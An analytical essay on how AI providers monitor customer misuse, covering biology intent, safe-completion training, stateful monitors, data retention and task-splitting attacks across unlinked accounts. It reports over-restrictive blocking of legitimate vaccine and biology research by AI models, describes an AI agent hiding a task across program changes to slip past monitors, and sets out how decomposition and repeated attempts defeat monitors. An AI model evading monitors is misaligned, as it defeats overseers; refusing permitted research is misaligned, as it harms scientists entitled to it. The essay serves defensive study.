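Anthropic thinks open malice often marks an unsophisticated actor, because capable ones know that providers are watching and can make their work look beneficial. This is plausible, but the five biology cases cannot confirm it, because the company does not know whether any of the scientists meant harm. A researcher also may not be hiding anything, because they may not know the work's purpose either.

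Most researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet programme mentioned earlier, did not know that their work was meant for offensive use. Anthropic cites the account of Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who became the programme's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992. He described scientists who learned this only after promotion into an inner circle. A perfect lie detector would have cleared most of the staff, and the people who knew what the results were for might never have needed to ask a model anything.

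In a programme organised like this, the user's own intent matters less than who directs the work, who receives the results and what those results make possible. A provider can partly judge from the text what the results make possible, but it will usually need outside information to learn who directs the work and who receives the results. A scientist's honest explanation and real academic career are weak evidence about the programme, even though they are good evidence about the scientist.

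Anthropic also concludes that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits of highly technical biology and prevent the harm, because nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in that field. This follows from the argument above, at least where honest professionals need the same specifics as a weapons programme. The company goes further and says it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, which restricts them to vetted customers. That depends on vetting being able to detect what a monitor cannot, and a Biopreparat scientist with a genuine post and a sincere purpose might have passed.

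### Limiting the answer instead

A provider can also largely disregard intent and limit answers by the harm they could enable, regardless of who asks, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. The researchers gave one of those models, o3, two requests for the same information about setting off fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one, although either answer would have been equally dangerous.

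The new training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces replies and learns from the scores they receive. Two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and the other for safety (s), and the reward is the product:

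r = h × s

Suppose a detailed reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general reply scores 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.18 and 0.5, so training favors the general reply. A reply with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. The safety score depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Intent matters only when a user clearly states a wish to do harm. Yuan and colleagues want the model to refuse such a user even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

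To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made replies to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same for other prompts. On another 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, but the new version's safe replies scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

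The released models differed more. The risk of harm was moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to the biology prompts, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more capable and trained on different data, so the new method may explain only part of that improvement.

OpenAI's own models did most of the grading. Yuan and colleagues also recruited human reviewers, who compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, the reviewers judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the old one. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%, and the rest were ties. These results are useful support, but the recruiters chose people with a strong record in general knowledge work, who may not notice that an answer is useless to a virologist.

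The helpfulness scale has a similar weakness. A reply that only partly addressed the request, or that offered suitable alternatives, could score 3 out of 4. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the figures and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. This is reasonable advice, but a professional would still have to find the figures elsewhere. In the earlier formula, the method lowers B for honest specialists as well as H for malicious users.

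Someone also has to judge how much harm an answer could enable, which is difficult when the research is new. In the orthopoxvirus application, the same knowledge was both useful and dangerous, so withholding it would have denied the applicant much of what they wanted.

### What honest researchers lose

Broader restrictions block more legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but preferred it to delaying the model by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's testing, mostly by letting through more questions about health, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable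 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to the company's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists remain limited to Opus-class models while it sets up an access programme.

Opus 5 is also the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. Sending a query to Opus 5 instead of Fable therefore withholds only what Fable could add. This makes sense if Fable's added ability is the main danger, but it does not prevent the kind of help Opus 5 gave with that application.

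Researchers who study dangerous diseases probably run into such limits most often. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a scientist describes responding to a Nigerian government call for vaccines against Lassa fever. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help with parts of the work they treated as sensitive, while the Chinese model DeepSeek helped design the vaccine components, which the scientist is now ready to test. The post is one person's account and does not include the exact requests. The scientist supports safeguards but asks what they achieve if a refused user can turn to another model, and worries that they will hinder researchers more in poorer countries, where these diseases are common.

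If another model gives an equally good answer, blocking the request prevents little harm, and honest users lose little more than time. If the other model is worse, the block slows down honest and malicious users alike. The chikungunya case raises the same problem, since the platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

OpenAI has trained its models to give safe partial answers, but if one user's account is accurate, it still blocks some biology requests outright. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the user describes leaving Codex, the company's coding tool, to work overnight on a research task. The user says Codex stopped with a warning about biological research, and gave the same warning when asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed.

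SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, says that some scientists warn tighter limits could hold back medical breakthroughs such as new drugs. It also reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it gave him dangerous steps he had not asked about, and that he considered the safeguards added afterwards insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. If that were true of an answer, H would be small and the case for blocking it would be weak, so the companies cannot easily use this defence and also justify very broad restrictions on the same material.

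A narrower approach would restrict only the material that adds most to the danger. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes limiting access to a small set of pathogen data that pose particular risks when combined with AI, and keeping data open in almost all other areas. Governments would review the limits regularly. The proposal covers data, but a provider could limit chatbot answers in the same way. Most biologists would then notice little difference, although the Lassa researcher might still be refused, because a list of dangerous pathogens could well include Lassa virus.

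## Following one account over time

Restricting dangerous material doesn't stop a malicious customer who never asks for any. The Moscow procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and no sensible rule would keep a model from helping with those. A monitor that follows the account can still gather evidence of malice, because each request may be slightly more typical of a malicious customer than of an honest one, and these differences add up over many requests.

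### How weak signs combine

Suppose there is 1 malicious account for every 100,000 honest ones, and that a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from a malicious account. One such request raises the odds of malice to 3 to 100,000. If the requests are independent, each further one multiplies the odds by three again. After ten:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.59

Odds of 0.59 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 37%. That easily justifies having someone read the account, but not a ban, because nearly two in three such accounts would be honest.

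A monitor that counts only the suspicious requests will overstate the danger, and the heaviest users will look malicious simply because they send the most requests. Suppose suspicious requests make up 3% of a malicious account's traffic and 1% of an honest account's. Every other request is then slightly more typical of an honest account (99% against 97%), and 100 of them reduce the odds that the account is malicious to about an eighth of what they were. An account with ten suspicious requests among 110 has about a 7% probability of being malicious.

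A bigger problem is that real requests are not independent. The 1% is an average over people with very different jobs. Most honest customers never ask for quotes on specialised sensors, while a purchasing clerk may do so all day. In the extreme case, 1% of honest accounts and 3% of malicious accounts send only such requests. The first request then brings the odds that the account is malicious to 3 to 100,000, or 0.003%, and the next nine don't change them. If each request after the first were 1.2 times as likely to come from a malicious account, ten would bring the probability to about 0.015%. The probability after the same ten requests can therefore be almost anywhere between 0.003% and 37%, depending on how far an honest job would explain all of them at once.

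Requests from one account are sometimes stronger evidence of malicious intent together than separately. Honest buyers ask for quotes and honest lawyers write about export controls, but few people do both while also hiding who will receive the goods. A monitor that only counts flags would miss this combination.

### Ways to read a long history

The simplest stateful monitor keeps a buffer of an account's past requests and answers and evaluates them together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe a defender who does this and blocks a user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. One of their examples is fraudsters who used a model to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Each cover letter looked like ordinary job hunting, so the provider had to compare many of them to detect the fraud. The defender needs a stable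 account to attach the history to, and has much less evidence when the requests come from accounts that nobody has linked.

Another of their examples shows that even a complete history can be ambiguous. Before a bomber blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, his questions to ChatGPT included how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which hunters and holidaymakers also ask.

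Rereading everything also takes a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every new message will have read n(n + 1) ÷ 2 messages by the nth, counting repeats, which comes to 5,050 for a conversation of 100 messages and 500,500 for one of 1,000. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way round this that they use to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, launched in October 2024. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see the overall pattern without reading every exchange. An unofficial rewrite of their post, with the same title, illustrates the need for this with a request to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or defrauding its advertisers, and a reviewer can't tell which from a single click.

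Sumers and colleagues call the method early research. A summary may leave out the detail that matters. "Drafted a request for quotes for sensors" would accurately describe some of the Moscow manager's work, but it omits the evasive description of the buyer. More text does not guarantee a better judgement either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were just given more history missed it, and only one that kept track of mounting suspicion caught it.

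Clustering can help a provider decide which accounts to examine with buffers and summaries. Anthropic's Clio system, described in Simon Willison's post *Clio*, uses Claude to summarise conversations, group them and analyse the groups. It is meant to filter out private details before anyone sees the result. Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff can search the group descriptions for prohibited activity, such as writing misleading fundraising emails for a campaign, and then pick out individual accounts for review.

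Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) reports that this led the company to ban a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam aimed at search engines. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the queries did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules by themselves, and that staff investigated before cutting the accounts off.

Clio gives customers less privacy when Anthropic uses it for enforcement than for research. In research, it anonymises and aggregates what it extracts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains. Enforcement staff have to trace a group of conversations back to an account so that they can ban it. Anthropic says it strictly limits this review to staff with a legitimate need.

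### How early monitors raise the alarm

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a cheap version of the stateful monitor in 2025, in which a small language model reads a user's requests in order and, after each one, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. To test this, they split harmful tasks into series of harmless-looking requests and had people check the results. They reported that such monitors performed well even with inexpensive models.

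Pramod and colleagues reused 582 of those harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series has 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. Gemma 4, an open model, played an agent that carried out the requests and also made up the results of the agent's searches, emails and other actions. The researchers then mixed unrelated harmless requests into a second copy of each harmful series. Their full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, many of which concern a different threat, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page to hijack the agent.

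The new element is timing. A monitor's first flag, at message t, counts as timely only if

E ≤ t ≤ X

where E is the message in which the agent first commits to something harmful and X is the one that achieves the user's overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent sets about sending a fraudulent email to a company's staff at message 25 and forwards their stolen passwords at message 68. A flag on the first message would have interrupted the user for no good reason, and one on message 71 would have come after the theft.

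Leaving timing aside, seeing the history clearly helps a monitor detect harm. When Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, and one that saw the whole conversation caught 96%. All nine models that ran both monitors also separated harmful from harmless transcripts better when they saw the whole conversation. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, mixing in harmless requests lowered the catch rates by only one to five percentage points.

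Timing was much worse. The next results also come from Gemma 4, and each threshold was set beforehand on separate harmless transcripts. The last of the four monitors first picks out telling quotations, then judges those instead of the whole conversation.

| What the monitor judges | Harmless transcripts flagged | Harmful: flagged too early | Harmful: flagged in time | Harmful: flagged too late | Harmful: never flagged |
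|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 8.6% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| All the tasks so far | 8.0% | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 13.0% | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Selected quotations | 8.0% | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The monitor that judged all the tasks flagged 89% of harmful transcripts before the agent had done anything harmful. This figure is partly an artefact of the scoring, because the monitor often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 early flags from several monitors. Eighteen marked preparation, such as drafting a forged document or profiling a private person, two marked steps that were already harmful, and one marked nothing suspicious.

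Many of these early flags give a provider's reviewer time to judge intent before anyone is harmed. But preparation is also the stage that most resembles honest work. For example, many people have legitimate reasons to draft a message to staff on behalf of an IT department.

The harmless transcripts in this test are also tasks of several steps, so honest users of agents could expect a similar false alarm rate, around one in ten. When Pramod and colleagues tried to hold false alarms to 2%, a limit used in related research, no threshold achieved it for five of the six combinations of monitor and threat they checked on Gemma 4. Four of the nine prompts they took from Chen and colleagues could not meet even the 10% limit on Gemma 4, because they gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts.

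The monitor that judged all the tasks flagged about 94% of harmful transcripts and 8% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of malice by about 12. This would raise the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 8,500, which is little more than two of the weak signs in the worked example would do together. A second flag on the same account would add even less evidence if the same honest job caused both.

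Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Most monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these, and monitors that judge the tasks as a whole usually rated the refusal as highly suspicious. The researchers count all these flags as mistakes because the agent did no harm. That fits a monitor meant to stop the agent, but a provider using one to judge customers might reasonably disagree, since a user who asked for something harmful and didn't get it has still revealed something about their intent.

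The benchmark probably overstates how well the monitors perform. One model wrote all of the agent's side of the conversations, and language models decided where the harm began. When a second model labelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message as the original label in only 67.5% of cases. Pramod and colleagues add that good results don't show how well a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary. The benchmark also covers only single conversations, while a real project may run for months.

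### Six weapons cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes six such projects, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, users were developing weapons software or specifications, and Anthropic found all four through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. The investigators were therefore probably searching a group of accounts in which malice was much more common than 1 in 100,000, so any weak sign they found was more likely to indicate real malice.

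The cell in northern Yemen had three programmes under way, including a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A monitor reading only the reviewer's session would have seen someone checking software for errors. The sessions together showed an engineering programme, and the cell's return to Claude within hours of its failed rocket test connected the software to a real weapon.

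In the anti-torpedo case, the user's later work contradicted the stated identity. A manufacturer in the US defence sector might well want help with a naval weapon, but it is much less likely to want a Chinese-language specification written to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer, a separate Chinese-language proposal of more than 200 pages, and a comparison of its own system with American ones. The user refined the proposal over many drafts and had Claude criticise each one in the role of a hostile reviewer. A false identity is hard to keep up through weeks of real work, because the work has to suit its actual recipient. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

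Another China-based user developed 12 versions of software for planning attacks on radars and air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Before that change, a monitor might have taken the project for an academic simulation. A provider that had cleared the account early on would have had to review it again. Account data and flagged content linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

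The Russian drone developers show how a long, ordinary history can hide a change of purpose. They opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not begin the drone project until the middle of May. Anthropic believes they were freelancers who did both civilian and military work. A monitor that averaged suspicion over an account's whole life would have given the new evidence too little weight after months of ordinary jobs, so recent activity needs its own score. The project itself was less ambiguous, since the developers trained their software on footage of combat in Ukraine and repeatedly used the same point in Donetsk Oblast as the demonstration target.

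Neither of the remaining two users was building a weapon. One, in China, spent dozens of sessions asking about directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with microwaves or similar energy, and about the companies that supply the parts. A journalist working from public sources could have asked much the same questions, but this user's own account of the work largely established who wanted the answers. The user claimed to be a defence intelligence writer in charge of a team of three, and had Claude draft briefings for restricted circulation among senior party, military or security officials.

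The procurement manager's case is the hardest of the six for an automated monitor. The work involved German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, oxygen systems for aircrew, encryption systems and a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. The manager said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical research. Claude helped compile price lists of about 40 items per tender and wrote to suppliers in English, Chinese and Russian.

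The emails to suppliers revealed a little more because they included a request for delivery to Russia, though they described the buyer only as someone in foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation. The manager then made the purpose clear in briefings to the design bureau's director, citing the European controls that applied, acknowledging that direct supply was blocked, and openly describing the purchases through third countries as a way to evade those controls.

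Suppose a briefing like that is 10,000 times as likely to come from someone evading sanctions as from anyone else. It would then be stronger evidence than eight of the weak signs in the worked example combined. It also changes how to interpret the other requests, since a vague email that could have reflected ordinary commercial discretion now looks like part of the plan. A monitor can make that connection only if it sees both documents. Even then, Anthropic could not confirm whether the customers for some of the orders belonged to the Russian government or defence industry.

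The manager and the intelligence writer both had Claude write the papers that exposed them. A buyer who used the model only for quotes would have left only the mundane requests, and published cases cannot show how many such buyers there are. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for traffic about powerful explosives and weapons development. These may detect more work like the Yemeni cell's, but a request for oxygen systems contains little for them to detect.

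### The price of keeping conversations

A provider can add up only the evidence it still has. If the ten requests in the worked example arrived evenly over 100 days and the provider deleted everything after 30, it would never hold more than about three of them. The odds would reach 27 to 100,000 instead of 59,049 to 100,000. With zero data retention, the provider has to judge each request without the earlier ones. It can still keep its classifiers' scores without the text, but the scores for a procurement clerk's emails would be low and uninformative.

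When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their requests and the models' answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Forrester also objected that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of the safeguards, without real public governance.

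Businesses also had practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists several from banks, law firms, healthcare companies and others. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Rules restrict who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read a flagged conversation containing it. According to Anthropic, these customers mostly accepted that retention had a safety purpose, but many still found it difficult to use the models.

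On 19 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing an alternative, "Private Safety Processing", with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system is supposed to identify patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while the customer keeps zero data retention.

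Anthropic changed its data retention rule less than three months after introducing it. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default minimum retention period for every Fable and Mythos model, including those sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic then deletes the data automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

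Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Classifiers still check their requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse. OpenAI also keeps API data for up to 30 days by default and offers zero data retention to customers it approves.

Anthropic's compulsory retention rule covers only its most capable models. Its other models follow whatever retention terms the customer has agreed to, and nearly all the misuse in the September report, including the six weapons cases, involved those models. The rule makes sense as a precaution about what Fable and Mythos could enable, but it does not close the gap used by the life-sciences platform, whose customers reached Claude through a zero-retention service for models outside the rule.

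The temporary exemption is meant to last until Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is ready. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Under the new scheme, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

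This may well work better than review by Anthropic for a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen key, because the bank knows what its staff are supposed to be doing. It works badly if the customer is the culprit, since the dating-app studio would have received the warnings about its own fraud. The scheme therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic makes eligible. OpenAI's design at least sends the signal to the provider. But if OpenAI keeps no text, its staff presumably have nothing to read when a customer disputes the signal, and at the error rates Pramod and colleagues measured, many of those customers would be right.

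## Tasks split across several accounts

Following an account works much less well when one person uses several. In the earlier example, ten requests that were each three times as likely to come from a malicious account brought the probability of malice to about 37%. If the same person sends two of those requests from each of five accounts, and the provider cannot connect the accounts, the odds for each account are only

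(1 ÷ 100,000) × 3² = 9 ÷ 100,000

This is a probability of about 0.009%, or one malicious account for every 11,000 honest ones with the same record. The provider has received the same ten requests, but it lacks the evidence that they came from one person or organisation.

Linking only some of the accounts gives a much lower probability than linking all of them. A provider that connects three of the five accounts can combine six requests, which brings the probability to about 0.7%. Adding the fourth account raises it to about 6%, and adding the fifth brings it back to 37%. False links inflate the probability. If ten strangers each sent one such request, the probability for each would be 0.003%, but a provider that mistook them for a single customer would calculate 37%.

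Researchers began to study task splitting in language models in 2024. Brown and colleagues credit this early work to Glukhov and colleagues, who studied how forbidden information leaks through permitted answers, and Jones and colleagues, who showed that a weak model without safeguards can use task splitting to get help from a stronger, safer one. Threat reports describe similar behaviour but don't always show how far it extends across accounts. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group, divided its intrusions into tasks that each looked reasonable on their own, and Anthropic pieced the evidence together from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not specify how the group had spread the work across identities.

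### Comparing requests from different accounts

A provider that cannot link accounts by owner can still compare their requests. A 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues shows why this comparison is needed. Its questions, 50 on biology and a smaller set on cybersecurity, are ones that weak models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. The researchers split these questions into harmless-looking parts, did the same with questions that models readily answer, and tested whether detectors could distinguish the two groups of parts.

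The results are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks, which favours the defender, raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but split questions remained harder to detect.

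The researchers then judged whole users, each with between 10 and 400 requests. The monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a language model read them together. With the open model Llama-3-70B as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms still increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

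This monitor, like any that follows a single account, needs a stable identifier for each user. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but argue that new accounts take effort, may require new payment details and can create unusual patterns of their own.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares requests from all accounts as they arrive, without using the identifier. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then computes an embedding of the request, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough and otherwise starts a new one.

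Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. The system calls in a language model to read them together if the new request is itself fairly suspicious, or if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > T

Here s₁ to sₖ are the k highest scores in the cluster and T is the threshold. Several moderately suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. Comparing each request with cluster centres also takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. If a million earlier requests formed 10,000 clusters, the system would make 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The researchers report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic.

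The system was tested on cybersecurity exercises that one AI model had divided among several others and that were hidden among ordinary coding and web tasks. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten honest conversations for every attacking one, the system caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of honest conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. With 100 honest conversations for every attacking one, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

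Comparing accounts clearly helped, but attackers still made up an unusually large share of the traffic. If only one conversation in 100,000 were malicious, a 1.5% false alarm rate would mean refusing about 1,500 honest conversations for each malicious one in the traffic. Brown and colleagues found that the system's advantage narrows as the amount of honest traffic grows very large.

Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters also attacked successive versions of it for two months. Parts of one task sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the system to address both problems. To their surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack even after switching accounts. Such repetition links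 accounts through the attacker's habits rather than account data, so it helps only when the attacker repeats something recognisable.

### Detection without any account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no account data. It treats all traffic as one anonymous stream and looks for requests that serve the same harmful goal. This is difficult because two parts of one task may concern quite different subjects, so an ordinary embedding would place them far apart.

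The researchers therefore use two encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers. One represents the literal meaning of a request. They trained the other to give similar numbers to parts of the same harmful goal, even when their subjects differ, and to give harmless requests numbers unlike those. The training doesn't group harmless requests together, since that could move them closer to the harmful ones.

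For each new request, the system first looks for an earlier one with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise it blocks the request if

max (z · zⱼ) > τ

where z is the list of numbers that the trained encoder gives the new request, zⱼ is the list for an earlier request, and τ is a fixed threshold. The product z · zⱼ is larger when the two lists are more alike, so a single sufficiently similar earlier request is enough for a block.

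The researchers trained and tested TwinGate on about 3.6 million requests, which included parts of more than 8,600 harmful goals. It caught more than 76% of the harmful goals it had not encountered in training, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. When the researchers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, their success rate peaked at 18%, compared with about 99% against a model without the defence.

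A goal counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one of its parts. In a related test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker had typically received one or two answers by then. The share of goals caught fell from 77% to 73% when TwinGate required two similar earlier requests before blocking, and to 51% when it required three.

A false alarm rate of 0.2% is low for a monitor that remembers earlier requests, but the harmless requests in the test came mostly from general collections of instructions and conversations. They were not chosen to include people who needed the same information as the attackers. For example, one harmful goal in the paper, arson for insurance money, is split into questions about how old wiring causes fires. Electricians and landlords ask such questions too, so a fair test of false alarms would need to include many of their requests.

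### Identical records with different outcomes

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) examines that situation and sets limits on what any system like TwinGate can achieve. Bowen Sun is the first author of this paper and the earlier one.

It distinguishes between "linkable groups" and "access coalitions". A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for instance because they came from the same account. An access coalition is a party that can combine all the answers it receives. One person with five unconnected accounts forms one coalition but five linkable groups. A company account may be one linkable group even though it serves several employees who never share their answers. A correct link between accounts also doesn't prove a shared purpose, as the ordinary freelance accounts connected with the Russian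 drone group showed.

Suppose a harmful task has three parts, and the provider receives a request for each part from a different account. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers on their own computer, or three strangers who never meet might each need one of the answers. The text, accounts, order and timing of the requests could be identical in both cases.

A monitor that has only these records must make the same decisions in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in one world and nothing bad happens in the other. If it blocks one, it stops the attacker in one world and wrongly refuses a stranger in the other. A better classifier cannot solve this, because its scores, summaries and embeddings all come from the same records. The model's draft answers also contain no information about who will combine them.

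The argument does not show that both worlds are equally likely. A provider might know, for example, that strangers rarely send these three requests within a minute of one another. Sun and colleagues let their ideal monitor use any such pattern, along with the full request history and perfect knowledge of what each request provides. The monitor's success then depends on the pattern in which honest people usually request the same parts.

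If honest people usually return to the same accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can refuse an unfamiliar account's first request for a sensitive part of a task, then allow such requests when the account returns. Long-standing customers lose very little. But if honest people also tend to arrive through new accounts, a new account is no more suspicious than any other, and the monitor has to treat attackers and honest users alike.

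The cost of protection in that case is easy to work out. To stop a task, the monitor has to withhold at least one of its parts from everyone, and it does the least damage if it chooses the part that the fewest honest people want. In the paper's data, which cover 91 tasks, this means refusing 1,998 of 11,393 honest requests for the same parts, or 17.5%. A provider that can tolerate fewer refusals can apply the rule only some of the time. The attacker's lowest possible success rate is then

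a = 1 − β ÷ d

where β is the share of these honest requests that the provider is willing to refuse and d is the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack. The formula applies as long as β is no larger than d. With β at 1% and d at 17.5%, about 94% of attacks succeed. When honest people return to recognisable accounts, d falls to about 0.8%, and a provider willing to refuse 1% can stop every attack.

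These figures are for an attacker who gets only one attempt at each part. If people can try again after a refusal, and the provider still refuses at most 1% of these honest requests, the attacker's success rate in the favourable case rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The attacker learns much more from each refusal than the provider does, because the attacker knows that a particular approach failed, while the provider cannot tell whether it stopped an attacker or annoyed an honest customer.

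Part of this deterioration depends on how the provider counts wrongful refusals. An honest user whom the monitor refuses five times adds five to the total. The provider could instead count only the honest users who never get an answer, once each. Sun and colleagues show that under this measure, when honest users and attackers look alike, the limit for an ideal monitor does not depend on the number of attempts. A provider might reasonably prefer this measure, since a user who succeeds on the second attempt has lost little, but it would still face the limit for a single attempt.

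### Testing ten policies

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on 91 synthetic programming tasks with unauthorised purposes. Commercial models refused each task when asked for it directly. A freely available model could not complete it alone, but could when given answers to a set of individually acceptable requests. For each part of each task, the researchers also generated honest requests from harmless settings and checked that the answers provided the same working function, which produced the 11,393 matched requests. They added a large collection of ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks.

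They limited wrongful refusals to 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The total share of honest requests that a provider refuses is

total = q × m + (1 − q) × b

where q is the share of honest requests that touch a sensitive capability, m is the refusal rate for those requests, and b is the refusal rate for the rest. If 10% of honest requests touch a sensitive capability and both refusal rates are at their limits, the total is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 0.55%.

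The ten policies included one that did nothing and one with perfect knowledge of what each request provides. The researchers set the thresholds using some tasks and tested the policies on others. The table gives results for some of the policies on 21 of the test tasks, with one attempt at each part. The last row is a reference case, separate from the ten policies, that no provider could run from its own request records.

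| What the policy uses | Tasks the attacker completed | Matched honest requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A harm score for the current request | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
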